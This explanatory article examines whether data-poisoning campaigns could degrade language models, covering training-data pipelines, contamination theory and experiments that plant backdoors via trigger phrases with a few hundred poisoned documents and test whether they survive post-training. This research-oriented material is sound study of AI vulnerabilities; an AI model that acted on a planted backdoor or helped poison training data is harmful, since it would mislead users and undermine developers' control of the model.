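# Could a data-poisoning campaign weaken AI models or bring down the AI industry?

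## How web text becomes a model, and what a poisoning campaign would have to achieve

Data poisoning means deliberately placing text, code or images in an AI model's training data to make the model perform worse or misbehave. In January 2026, an anonymous group called Poison Fountain began asking website owners to serve faulty code to the programs that collect this data. The group said it wanted to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", Futurism reported. Could such a campaign make AI models noticeably weaker, and could weaker models bring down the companies that sell them?

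The models in question are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They produce text one piece at a time, and they learn to do so from trillions of words, most of them copied from public websites. The copied text goes through several stages of processing before the model is finished, and most of those stages can remove a poisoned page.

### From a web page to a released model

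The large AI companies disclose little about those stages, but the Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute, discloses nearly everything. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the training of a family of its language models from the first crawl to the last test. The largest has 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which is small compared with the leading commercial systems, but those systems probably go through much the same stages. A page of subtly faulty program code on somebody's personal website can serve as an example.

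A crawler, a program that follows links and copies what it finds, has to fetch the page. Some companies run their own crawlers. OpenAI uses GPTBot to collect pages for possible use in training, and Anthropic uses ClaudeBot. A site owner can turn either away with a line in robots.txt, a file of instructions for crawlers. Other developers take their pages from Common Crawl, an organisation that has published snapshots of the web for many years. The Olmo 3 team used 104 of these snapshots, the last from December 2024. A poisoned page can fail at this stage because no crawler finds it or because it goes online after the collecting has stopped. Olmo 3's web data, for example, cannot include anything that Poison Fountain put on the web in 2026.

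Next, software extracts the readable text and discards menus, footers, advertisements and formatting code. The remaining text is measured in tokens, the units a model processes. A token is usually a word or part of a word. For example, "poisoning" might be split into "poison" and "ing". In Olmo 3's cleaned web data, a token averages about 4.5 characters and a page about 840 tokens. In *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025), simply stripping the formatting left about 100 billion tokens per crawl, while a tool that keeps only the main text of each page left about 45 billion. The second method therefore removed more than half of the text that the first kept, and would have removed any poison in that text too.

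Crude rules then filter the pages. The Olmo 3 team removed pages that came from blocklisted sites, were very short or very long, were full of symbols or internal repetition, contained common spam phrases, or were not in English. This cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion. None of the rules tests whether a page is true, although the rule about symbols may well remove a page that is mostly program code.

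The next step is removing duplicates. For Olmo 3, exact copies made up 67% of the remaining documents, and near-copies made up 23% of what was left after that. Removing both brought the collection to 9.8 billion documents, and a last pass deleted long passages that recurred across pages. Some developers remove duplicates earlier. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes another dataset built from Common Crawl, whose developers removed exact duplicates before applying the blocklist. Removing them cut the dataset from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. The order hardly matters to a poisoner, because either way a thousand copies of one poisoned page are reduced to one, while a page with its own wording is kept whether or not it is true.

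Quality filtering is less blunt. The Olmo 3 team trained a small classifier to distinguish explanatory answers and chatbot conversations from a sample of ordinary web text, then used it to score every page. The score measures how closely a page resembles a helpful answer, so a page that is wrong can still score well. The team sorted the pages into 24 topics with 20 quality levels each, then removed the lowest levels and repeated the highest. In the example that Ettinger and colleagues plot, the bottom 40% is removed and the top 5% appears seven times. This stage can therefore remove a poisoned page or, if the page scores highly enough, include it several times.

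The developer must still choose the mixture, which is how much of each kind of text the model will read. The team trained many tiny models on different mixtures, fitted a statistical model to their scores, and picked the proportions with the best predicted result. Web pages made up 76.1% of the final 5.93 trillion tokens, academic PDFs 13.6%, and code from GitHub, a site where programmers store their work, 6.9%. Our page of faulty code is not on GitHub, so it can enter only as web text, but the chosen mixture gives software pages more weight than they have in the raw crawl.

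By this point 3.15 billion of the original 252.6 billion web documents remain, or about one in 80. Most of the documents removed were copies, spam or text in other languages, so this ratio is not a poisoned page's chance of survival. About a third of the distinct pages in the cleaned pool contributed something to the final mixture. A poisoned page's chance might be higher or lower than that, depending on how the filters classify it.

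Pretraining is the first and largest training stage. At each position in the mixture, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. No filter operates at this stage, but every correct page on the same programming problem counteracts the faulty page by pushing the parameters the other way. Developers also test the model during training, so they might notice a large general decline early.

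Olmo 3 then went through a shorter stage called midtraining, on 100 billion tokens of more carefully selected text. Web pages made up just over a quarter of it. Other models had generated more than half, some of it by rewriting human text. For one collection of Python code, the team discarded files with syntax errors and had a model rewrite the rest. A syntax check doesn't catch logic errors, and the model might fix or copy them when it rewrites the code.

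Post-training turns the pretrained model into a product. The developer trains it on worked examples, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a check, such as a correct mathematical result or a program that runs as it should. This should weaken a habit of writing faulty code, because faulty code would earn less reward. A bad habit that never comes up during post-training would not be corrected this way, so narrower poisoning could survive. Anthropic lists surviving post-training among the difficulties an attacker faces.

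Before releasing a model, the developer tests it a final time. If the results are poor, the developer can withhold the model, return to a version saved earlier in training, remove suspect data and train again, or keep offering the previous model, which newly poisoned data cannot affect.

### Measuring the damage and the dose

Loss and perplexity both measure how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave the right token a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another, the two losses are 0.69 and 2.08 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and the average is 1.39 nats per token. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, here e^1.39, or about 4, which means the model was on average as uncertain as someone picking among four equally likely tokens. A rise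 in loss from 2.00 to 2.05 lifts perplexity from 7.39 to 7.77, but only a separate test can show how much worse the model is at writing a program or answering a medical question.

The dose also has two measures. The poison count is the absolute number of poisoned documents in the training data. The poison share, written ε, is the fraction of training tokens that is poisoned:

ε = (number of poisoned documents × average tokens per document) ÷ total training tokens

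One experiment, which Anthropic ran with the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, used 250 poisoned documents. They held about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. The same 250 documents would make up about 0.000007% of Olmo 3's mixture. Poisoning 1% of that mixture would take some 59 billion tokens, or roughly 70 million pages of average length, all of which would have to get past the filters.

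The size of the campaign needed depends on whether the damage is determined by the number of poisoned documents or by their share of the training data. If a fixed number is enough, a handful of people could supply it, and the growth of training data gives no protection. If the share matters, a campaign has to grow along with the data to keep its effect.

### What kind of poisoning, and whether it is training at all

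General poisoning aims to make a model worse at everything. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), calls it availability poisoning because it is meant to make the system unusable. In an early example cited by NIST, researchers wrote spam containing long runs of words typical of legitimate email, and a filter trained on these messages began to flag legitimate email as spam.

Targeted poisoning aims at one topic or situation. AIhub's *What is AI poisoning?* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of an attacker who publishes many web pages claiming that eating lettuce cures cancer, so that a model trained on them repeats the claim to people who ask about cancer treatment. The same model could still translate French and solve equations as before.

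A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. In the Anthropic experiment, each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, then a fixed trigger phrase, then random gibberish. These documents were meant to make the model write normally until the phrase appeared, then produce gibberish.

Poison Fountain's stated aim is to damage AI models in general, but the material it supplies is faulty code, which would most directly affect their coding ability. Experiments would be needed to show whether any damage there would spread to other skills.

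Many reported cases of "poisoned" chatbots involve no training. Chatbots can also fetch web pages while answering a question, which is called retrieval, and a false page can spoil the answer without changing the model. OpenAI uses separate crawlers for training, for its search feature and for pages fetched in response to a user's question, though it says that one crawl may serve both training and search if a site permits both. Timing usually distinguishes retrieval from training. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a writer who spent 20 minutes on an invented ranking of hot-dog-eating technology journalists, with himself at the top, and found leading chatbots repeating it in under 24 hours. Despite the post's title, this was almost certainly retrieval, since pretraining alone takes weeks. Retrieval probably also explains a case in *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI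 systems* (Gray, 2026), in which the AI summary on the search engine DuckDuckGo stated for a while that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Retrieval errors can mislead many people, but they can end as soon as the page disappears or the search engine stops using it, whereas behaviour learned in training lasts until somebody trains it out or replaces the model.

### Four claims that need separate evidence

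The argument that poisoning could bring down the AI industry depends on four claims: poisoned text gets into the training data, it changes some of the model's behaviour, it lowers the model's general capability, and the lower capability ruins the industry. Each claim can be true while the next is false, but people who argue about poisoning often treat evidence for one as proof of another.

Finding poisoned pages in a public training dataset shows only that they got into the dataset. The web was full of errors before anyone added them deliberately, and models routinely learn from pages that contradict one another. To show that the poison changed a model's behaviour, a researcher has to compare the model with one trained on the same data without the poison, or at least show that the model behaves in a way that nothing else would explain.

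Poisoning can change a model's behaviour without reducing its general capability. Experimenters count a backdoor attack as a success only if the model behaves normally when the trigger is absent. A successful backdoor is therefore evidence that an attacker can control a narrow behaviour with a given dose of poison, but it can't be used to estimate how much poison would make the model worse at arithmetic, law and programming together.

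Whether weaker models would bring down the industry depends on factors outside the models. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes the movement's goal as feeding bad information to future systems until they become less useful. A poisoned model can be worse than it would have been with clean data and still be better than last year's, so customers may not notice the damage. Its developer can also spend more on filtering or buy other data. For the companies to fail, the damage would have to persist despite these measures and cost them more revenue or investment than they could afford to lose.

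A campaign might hurt the industry without lowering models' general capability if targeted poisoning of, say, medical answers or banking software frightened customers away. This argument rests on trust and liability, so supporting it would require evidence about customers, which capability tests don't provide.

### What "meaningfully reduce" could mean

A campaign could make models worse by an amount that researchers can measure but nobody else would notice, so it matters what counts as a meaningful reduction. The least demanding definition is a lower score at equal compute (the amount of calculation used in training). To test for this, an experimenter trains two models of the same size on the same number of tokens with the same procedure, one on clean data and one on poisoned data, and gives both the same tests. Ettinger and colleagues already use a similar trial to judge new data sources.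 They continue training one copy of a model on 5 billion tokens of the candidate data plus 5 billion tokens of web text, and another copy on 10 billion tokens of web text, then compare the scores. The same trial could be used to test a poisoned source.

A delay in months is a more demanding standard, because the developer can respond. It measures how much later the company reaches a given level of capability than it would have without the poison. If the best score on a test rises by 12 points a year and poison takes off 2 points, the delay is about two months, provided progress otherwise continues at the same pace. Repeating a ruined training run also takes time. Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days from the start of training to evaluation, at a computing cost that the team puts at $2.75 million. A company that discovered the damage only at the end could lose about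 that long on a model of that size, or less if it could restart from a version saved before the damage began.

The strongest meaning is a permanent limit on capability that developers could not pass however long they worked or however much they spent. Poisoning could impose such a limit only if developers could not filter out the bad data, train successfully despite it or do without it. The text collected before the campaign would also have to be insufficient, and there is a lot of it. The snapshots behind CuraWeb run from 2013 to 2024, and a campaign that began in 2026 cannot alter them.

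## Theory: how much damage a given share of bad data should do

In theory, the damage from poisoned data depends less on its share of all the training data than on its share of the text about the same subject. This follows from basic probability if the model learns perfectly. Real models don't, and researchers have recently proposed several theories of how much worse the damage can be for them.

### The ideal learner's bound

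Let P be the distribution of clean text and Q the distribution of the poison. If ε is the poison share, the training data follow the mixture

M = (1 − ε)P + εQ

Statisticians call this the Huber contamination model. An ideal learner, meaning a model with unlimited capacity that trains perfectly on unlimited data, would predict exactly M, because no other prediction has a lower average loss on this data.

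Suppose the context gives no clue as to whether a text is poisoned. The ideal learner then gives a clean token *w* the probability (1 − ε)P(*w*) + εQ(*w*), which is at least (1 − ε)P(*w*). Taking the negative logarithm gives

loss on *w* ≤ (loss without poison) − ln(1 − ε)

so the loss on clean text rises by at most −ln(1 − ε) per token. For small shares this is almost the same as ε: 0.001 nats at 0.1% poison, 0.01 at 1% and 0.105 at 10%. Perplexity rises by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ε), so 1% poison can add about 1%. The inequality holds for any Q, so a cleverly designed poison can't exceed it either.

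Most poison arrives in whole documents, and a model can usually recognise a page of gibberish within a few words. The same inequality then applies to whole documents, with ε as the share that are poisoned. The ideal learner gives a clean document at least (1 − ε) times the probability it would have had without the poison. A document's loss is the sum of its tokens' losses, so the loss for the entire document rises by at most −ln(1 − ε). At 1% poison, the loss on a page of 840 tokens (the average in Olmo 3's web data) would rise by at most about 0.01 nats in total, or 0.000012 per token.

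Recognisable junk does more harm by taking up space. A developer who trains on a fixed number of tokens gets 1% less clean text if 1% of the tokens are junk. A scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts loss from the size of the model and the amount of data, can put a number on this. Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), fitted

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

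where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. At Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion tokens the last term is about 0.109 nats, and removing 1% of the tokens raises it by 0.0003. That is small, but still some 25 times the rise of 0.000012 per token. The developer can also undo it by training on 1% more text.

### Where real training departs from the ideal

The bound assumes that training finds the best possible fit, but in practice optimisation can fail. A run of strange text might push the parameters to values from which the model recovers slowly or not at all. Developers commonly limit this risk by capping the size of each update and saving the model at intervals, but the bound gives no way to estimate it.

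Real models also have limited capacity, and parameters that store poison are not available for anything else. This need not do much harm if the poison is random. *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (Ru, Xie and colleagues, 2025) analyses a mixture of clean text and noise, assuming that no passage could have come from both. In this analysis, when the model's probability on clean text falls by a small amount δ, its probability on the noise rises by only δ/k. The number k grows at least in proportion to e raised to the loss on the noise, so it is very large for random tokens, which are almost impossible to predict. Below a certain noise share, the best fit to the mixture is therefore the same as the best fit to clean text alone. Above that share, the harm stays small as long as k is large.

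The team checked this on models the size of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Adding 5% random tokens raised the loss on clean text by only 0.2%. If the clean loss was around 3 nats, as is usual for such models, the increase was about 0.006 nats, compared with the 0.051 nats that the per-token bound allows. The increase was even smaller when the team compared models that had seen equal amounts of clean text, so part of it came from random tokens displacing clean ones.

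The theory also predicted that noise clustered around a narrow range of tokens would raise the loss less than evenly spread noise, because it is easier to learn, and it did. However, a limit on the increase in loss does not fully limit the harm to a model's usefulness. When Ru and colleagues attached a simple linear classifier to the model trained on clustered noise, it scored about 1.4 points below the clean model on four text-classification tests, though the difference disappeared when the classifier was a small neural network.

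Fluent falsehoods are a bigger problem for the bound, because most tokens have nothing to do with whether a statement is true. If a page about a drug gives the maximum dose as 400 mg instead of 40 mg, nearly every token on it is good training material, and the one wrong number hardly affects the average loss.

Small error rates per token can also add up over a long output. If every token in a 1,000-token program had an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, 63% of programs would contain at least one wrong token. But that pattern would require errors scattered through everybody's code, and a campaign controls only its own files. If 0.1% of the training files were faulty, an ideal learner given no particular request would write about one program in 1,000 in the faulty style and the rest cleanly.

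### Rare topics

A small campaign has its best chance when users ask about something specific, as they usually do. For example, a training set of a billion documents might include 200 that explain how to use an obscure software library. An attacker adds 200 pages that all give the same wrong instruction. Those pages are only 0.00002% of the training set, but they are half of the documents about the library, so an ideal learner asked how to use it would give the wrong instruction half the time.

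More generally, let *s* be the poison's share of the text on a topic:

*s* = (poisoned documents on the topic) ÷ (all documents on the topic)

The loss on a correct answer about the topic can rise by up to −ln(1 − *s*). The maximum rise is 0.69 nats with 200 poisoned pages and 2.3 nats with 1,800. A rise of 2.3 nats cuts the correct answer's probability to a tenth of what it was. If the subject had two million clean documents, the same 1,800 pages would make *s* less than 0.1%.

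This is consistent with the bound on whole documents, which limits the total rise in loss to almost nothing at such a low overall share. The poisoned pages also make the library a more common subject, which lowers the loss on its name. In the example with 200 poisoned pages, the model becomes twice as likely to bring up the library, so the loss on the name falls by 0.69 nats, exactly offsetting the rise on the answer. The average loss over the page therefore stays the same. But when a user types the library's name, the model doesn't have to predict it, so only the rise on the answer affects that user.

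The *s* needed to change what users see depends on how the model picks its answer and how far the clean sources agree. If all the clean pages agreed, a model that always gives the most likely answer would switch to the poisoned one only when *s* passed 50%. If the clean pages split 60 to 40 and the poisoned pages gave the minority answer, it would switch at about 17%. Data processing can also change *s*. If a quality filter repeated the 200 poisoned pages seven times, as the Olmo 3 team did with its highest-scoring pages, and kept one copy of each of the 200 clean ones, *s* would be 87.5%. A real model may still reject a false instruction because it conflicts with what the model has learned about similar libraries, an effect this simple count leaves out.

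A small group could plausibly spoil a model's knowledge of a few obscure subjects, but making it worse at everything by outweighing the clean text would take a campaign comparable in size to that text. To match the clean text on topics that make up 1% of the training data, an attacker needs about as much poison, which is again about 1% of the data. Spreading the same poison over more topics lowers *s* on each.

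### Rare triggers

A backdoor trigger is the extreme case of a rare topic. If a phrase never appears in clean text, every document that contains it is poisoned, so *s* is 100%. No clean text contradicts the behaviour that the poison attaches to the phrase, whether the training data contain a million documents or a trillion.

In that case, the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data, which fits the 250-document experiment by Anthropic and its partners. But the mixture formula can't predict the number 250, because it assumes unlimited data, so any share above zero amounts to unlimited poisoned examples. A real model needs enough examples to learn the pattern.

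Two theories published in 2026 come closer to describing how a real learner picks up a trigger, although both cover simple classifiers, not language models. In both, the clean data form two bell-shaped (Gaussian) clusters, one per class. The attacker takes some examples from one class, shifts them in a chosen direction (the trigger) and relabels them as the other class. The attack succeeds if the trained classifier mislabels new examples shifted in the same direction.

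*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) studies regularised linear models, in which training penalises large parameters. The paper assumes that the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of dimensions and that the trigger is unrelated to the difference between the classes. For squared loss, it proves that the most effective trigger lies in the direction in which the data vary least. Clean examples carry little information about that direction, so they do little to counteract the trigger. By analogy, a phrase that ordinary text never contains should make a good trigger, though nobody has proved this for language models.

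They also found that strengthening the trigger in the training examples helps the attack only up to a point if the trigger used at test time stays the same strength. Examples with a very strong trigger are so easy to classify that they barely influence the model's parameters. Accuracy on clean data rises as the training trigger gets stronger. The same patterns appeared in ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, when they poisoned 5% of its training images.

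*Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyzes how strong a backdoor trigger must be when the attacker controls only a small fraction π of one class. It compares a linear classifier with a single "quadratic neuron", which can also respond to the square of one feature of the input. For the linear classifier, the required strength grows as π^(−1/2), so an attacker with a hundredth of the poison needs a trigger ten times as strong. For the neuron, it grows as π^(−1/4), so the same attacker needs a trigger only about 3.2 times as strong. Learning a feature that detects the trigger thus reduces the strength the attack needs. Accuracy on clean data changes only in proportion to π², so a developer who checks it is unlikely to notice the attack.

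The proof sets the neuron's feature to the direction that detects the trigger best. This is a fairly mild idealisation, because when Seddik and Seddik trained the feature as well, it reached between 0.6 and 0.95 of the maximum overlap with the trigger. The theory also assumes unlimited data, which is a more serious limit because it leaves no term for the number of poisoned examples. If an attacker keeps that number fixed while the clean data grow tenfold, the required trigger strength still rises by a factor of 1.8. The theory therefore makes it less surprising that attacks need a nearly constant number of poisoned examples, but doesn't derive that result. It is also unclear what trigger strength would mean when the trigger is a phrase in a text.

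### Poison designed for general damage

An attacker who wants a model to fail everywhere can approach the problem from the other end, by choosing a bad model and looking for data that would produce it. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, worked out when this is possible. Training settles where the average gradient, the combined push of all the examples on the parameters, is zero. A target model is "reachable" if some set of poisoned examples exactly cancels the push that the clean data exert at that point:

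(1 − ε) × (clean gradient) + ε × (poison gradient) = 0

In least-squares regression, which predicts numbers, an example's influence on the model grows without limit as the example gets more extreme. A single data point that is extreme enough can outweigh any amount of clean data, so any share of bad data above zero is enough. In logistic regression, which sorts examples into two classes, each poisoned example can contribute at most about 0.28 toward cancelling the influence of the clean data, however extreme it is. Below a certain share of poisoned data, the attacker therefore cannot reach the target with any choice of examples.

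For the target models in their image-recognition tests, Lu and colleagues calculated thresholds of between 0.98 and 2.48 poisoned examples per clean one, or roughly 50% to 71% of the training data. But each threshold applies to one particular bad model, and an attacker may settle for a less bad one. When the team added three poisoned images for every 100 clean ones, ResNet-18's accuracy on a standard image test fell from about 95% to 81%. With that much poison, an ideal learner's loss could have risen by only 0.03 nats. Well-designed poison can therefore exploit the limits of a real model and its training to do far more damage than the mixture bound allows.

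The attacker in these tests had advantages that a web campaign would lack. The team computed each poisoned image from the clean training data, the type of model and a target it had already built. The images could also contain values outside the normal range. In a test on handwritten digits, keeping the values within that range and applying a defence that removes outliers cut the damage to one network from 9.6 points to 4.4.

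For neural networks, exceeding the threshold is necessary for an attack to succeed but does not guarantee it. The threshold also falls as the number of possible outputs grows. With the roughly 50,000 tokens that GPT-2 chooses among, the most cautious version of the formula gives a threshold about 28 times lower than with two classes. The theory therefore rules out very few attacks on language models, although it doesn't provide a practical way to carry one out.

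### How fast the damage grows with the share

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, address general poisoning of language models directly. They measure the damage as the relative rise in perplexity on clean text,

Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of the clean model) − 1

and ask how it grows with ε. Their own training runs fit a power law, Δ ≈ Cε^a, with exponents that are not whole numbers and that change with the size of the model and the length of training. They found this odd because standard theory predicts an exponent of 2.

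A model with one parameter, θ, shows why the exponent is 2. Suppose the loss on clean text is ½*h*θ², which is lowest at θ = 0, and a poison share of ε adds a term ε*g*θ. The combined loss is lowest near θ = −ε*g*/*h*, so the parameter moves by an amount proportional to ε. Because the clean loss is flat at its minimum, small movements barely raise it. It rises by ε²*g*²/(2*h*), so halving the poison share quarters the damage.

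Halder and colleagues prove that this holds generically, for any number of parameters, under three conditions. The losses must be smooth enough to write as power series, the clean model must sit exactly at a minimum where the training loss curves upward in every direction, and the test loss must have its minimum at the same point.

A condition fails, for example, when clean text always continues "the capital of France is" with "Paris" and the poison always continues it with "Lyon". A language model would need an infinitely high score for "Paris" to give it a probability of exactly 1, so the clean loss has no minimum at any finite setting of the parameters. If the poison makes up a share ε of the data, the ideal learner's loss on "Paris" therefore rises by −ln(1 − ε), which is roughly proportional to ε, not ε². If the clean text instead reports flips of a fair coin and the poison always reports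 heads, the average loss on clean text rises by only about ε²/2. At 1% poison, the loss rises by 0.01 nats for the capital and 0.00005 for the coin.

Halder and colleagues propose a different way out of the quadratic rule, based on heavy-tailed data, in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. Suppose training caps the influence of any one example at a level K. A low cap discards useful information from rare clean examples, which causes an error proportional to K^(−β). A high cap lets the poison in, which causes an error proportional to εK^γ. The best compromise sets K at about ε^(−1/(β+γ)), and the damage then grows with the exponent

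a = 2β/(β + γ)

If β and γ are equal, the exponent is 1. It approaches 2 as β grows, because the tail then holds less information.

They solve one such case completely, a regression with heavy-tailed data in which the attacker shifts the labels by an amount that grows with the cap. The exponent depends on how much data there is per parameter. Suppose the chance of an example larger than *u* falls as *u*^(−*q*). If the data are plentiful, every parameter has many clean and many poisoned examples, so the clean data dilute the poison everywhere and the exponent is 2 − 2/*q*. If the number of examples per parameter stays limited, most parameters get no poisoned examples, but those that do have too little clean data to outweigh them, and the exponent is *q*/(*q* + 2). For *q* = 2, the exponent is 1 with plentiful data and 0.5 with limited data, and simulations confirm both values. The parameters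 with little clean data resemble the rare topics discussed above.

The team acknowledges that extending this regression result to language models is a hypothesis. Training for a limited time leaves some directions in parameter space barely learned, which might act like the cap. A measurement on one small model of 168 million parameters found the heavy-tailed pattern that the argument depends on. The theory predicts that the exponent starts near 1 early in training, then rises to between 1 and 2 in larger models and falls towards 0 in smaller ones. Halder and colleagues also warn that the law may change at very small poison shares, the shares a volunteer campaign could most realistically reach.

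What such a campaign could achieve depends heavily on the exponent. The table sets C to 1 for simplicity and counts pages of average length in Olmo 3's training mixture.

| Exponent a | Rise in perplexity at 0.1% poison | Poison share needed for a 1% rise | Pages needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0001% | 10% | about 700 million |
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | about 70 million |
| 0.5 | 3.2% | 0.01% | about 700,000 |

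For an ideal learner, Δ cannot exceed ε/(1 − ε), so an exponent below 1 cannot hold at very small shares. Measuring an exponent of 0.5 in a real model would suggest that its training was far from ideal. The value of C also matters and has to be measured by experiment.

### From loss to months

A 1% rise in perplexity is a rise in loss of about 0.01 nats. The scaling law from Hoffmann and colleagues can turn this into extra compute, if the developer divides the compute between parameters and data in the way that minimises the loss. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations. With the best division, the part of the loss above the floor of 1.69, written R, falls in proportion to compute^(−0.154). A developer who wants to cancel a penalty of 0.01 nats must multiply the compute by

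k = (R ÷ (R − 0.01))^6.51

For a training run of 6 × 10²³ operations, about the scale of the 2022 model Chinchilla, R is 0.239 and k is 1.32. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the compute used for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, compute grows 1.32-fold in 2.1 months (12 × ln 1.32 ÷ ln 5).

For a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, closer to the scale of recent leading models, R is only 0.085. The same 0.01 nats is a larger share of what remains to be gained, so k rises to 2.26 and the delay to 6.1 months. This second estimate is much less certain because it extrapolates far beyond the models Hoffmann and colleagues used to fit the formula.

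Both figures depend on the penalty staying at 0.01 nats as the model grows, compute continuing to grow at the same rate, and equal loss meaning equal capability. They also depend on the developer finding more text of the same quality, about 16% more tokens in the smaller run and 56% more in the larger. Better filtering or training methods would shorten the delay, and a shortage of good text would lengthen it.

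The damage depends on the kind of poison as well as the amount. If 1% of the training data were poison that the model cannot distinguish from clean text, an ideal learner's loss could rise by the full 0.01 nats, which would set the developer back by months. If the same 1% were recognisable junk, the developer would need to train on about 1% more text. That would be a delay of a little over two days, the time it takes for compute to grow by 1%.

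## Training experiments with targeted poison

Pretraining a language model is expensive, so most researchers who study poisoning have worked with small models or added the poison later, during fine-tuning. The 250-document experiment by Anthropic and its partners was the largest of its kind when it appeared in October 2025. The resulting paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), reports that the number of poisoned documents needed to create a backdoor barely changes as models and their training data grow.

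### 250 documents and a trigger phrase

The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, or 12 billion tokens for the smallest and 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training data. They trained each combination three times with different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

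The poison was meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The team had each model continue 300 pieces of ordinary text, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of the results. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was visibly degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but the attack failed at every size with 100.

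Poisoning the larger models may take little more than 100 documents. In Anthropic's published curves, the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models began to produce gibberish after roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents. The 600-million-parameter models needed about 150 to 250, and with 250 documents they ended up less affected than the others.

The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If the result had depended on the poison's share of the training data, the largest model would have needed over 20 times as many documents as the smallest.

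Leading commercial models are probably far outside the range the team tested. None of the 72 models had more than 13 billion parameters or was trained on more than about 40 tokens per parameter. Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model was trained on about 185 tokens per parameter. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code.

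The team also put the poison directly into the training data, so it never had to get past a filter. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, criticise earlier work on pretraining poison for ignoring filtering. Filtering matters here because a quality filter could easily remove a page that ends in several hundred random tokens.

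### Other behaviours and other stages of training

Gibberish is about the simplest behaviour a backdoor can produce, so Souly and colleagues also tried one that leaves the text coherent. They resumed pretraining Pythia, an openly documented model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a version saved halfway through. The poisoned documents switched from English to German after a trigger. With poison shares from 0.1% to 5%, models trained on the same number of poisoned documents switched language about equally often.

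This backdoor took more than 250 documents, at least in one version of the test. The team trained Pythia on several batches made up entirely of poisoned texts. A batch is the group of texts a model processes between updates to its parameters. The switch to German became reliable after four batches of 1,024 texts, or about 4,100 texts, regardless of whether the model had already trained on 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 batches of clean text.

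Packing the poisoned documents so densely into batches probably raised the number needed. In other runs, models needed more poisoned documents when each batch contained a higher proportion of them. The team suspects that a model has to go through a certain number of updates that include poison, and all the documents in a batch contribute to the same update. Poisoned documents from the web would be spread thinly across batches, so an attacker might need fewer than 4,100 of them for the same effect.

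The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in fine-tuning. The team trained Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed for the attack to work.

They then taught the German backdoor to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three, the success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. A formula the team fitted to these runs implies that a dataset 100 times larger needs only about a sixth more poisoned examples to reach 80%. They warn that quite different formulas could fit the data about as well.

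The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, had a larger effect. Raising it 16-fold cut the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. An attacker on the web can't control this setting and usually doesn't know its value.

*The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) examines a different fine-tuning backdoor and notes a similar pattern across earlier studies. An attack's success tends to depend on a small number of poisoned examples, often less than 1% of the data.

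### Whether backdoors survive further training

A backdoor that disappears during post-training never reaches users. Souly and colleagues continued training the backdoored Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps and found that the German backdoor slowly weakened. How fast it weakened depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they had only three mixtures to compare, so they drew no conclusion about why.

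The order of the data also mattered in fine-tuning. When all the poisoned examples came before the clean ones, the backdoor in Llama 3.1 was mostly ineffective by the end. After 100,000 clean examples, its success rate was close to zero.

The team also imitated safety training in a simplified form by teaching backdoored models to answer German questions in English. About 100 examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 cut it almost to zero in Pythia. This test favoured the defender because the examples corrected the same behaviour that the poison had taught, whereas a real developer would not know which behaviour to correct.

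A year earlier, in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether the effects of poisoning persist through more ordinary post-training. They pretrained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poison. Next, they trained the models on worked examples and then on pairs of better and worse answers, the first two steps of post-training.

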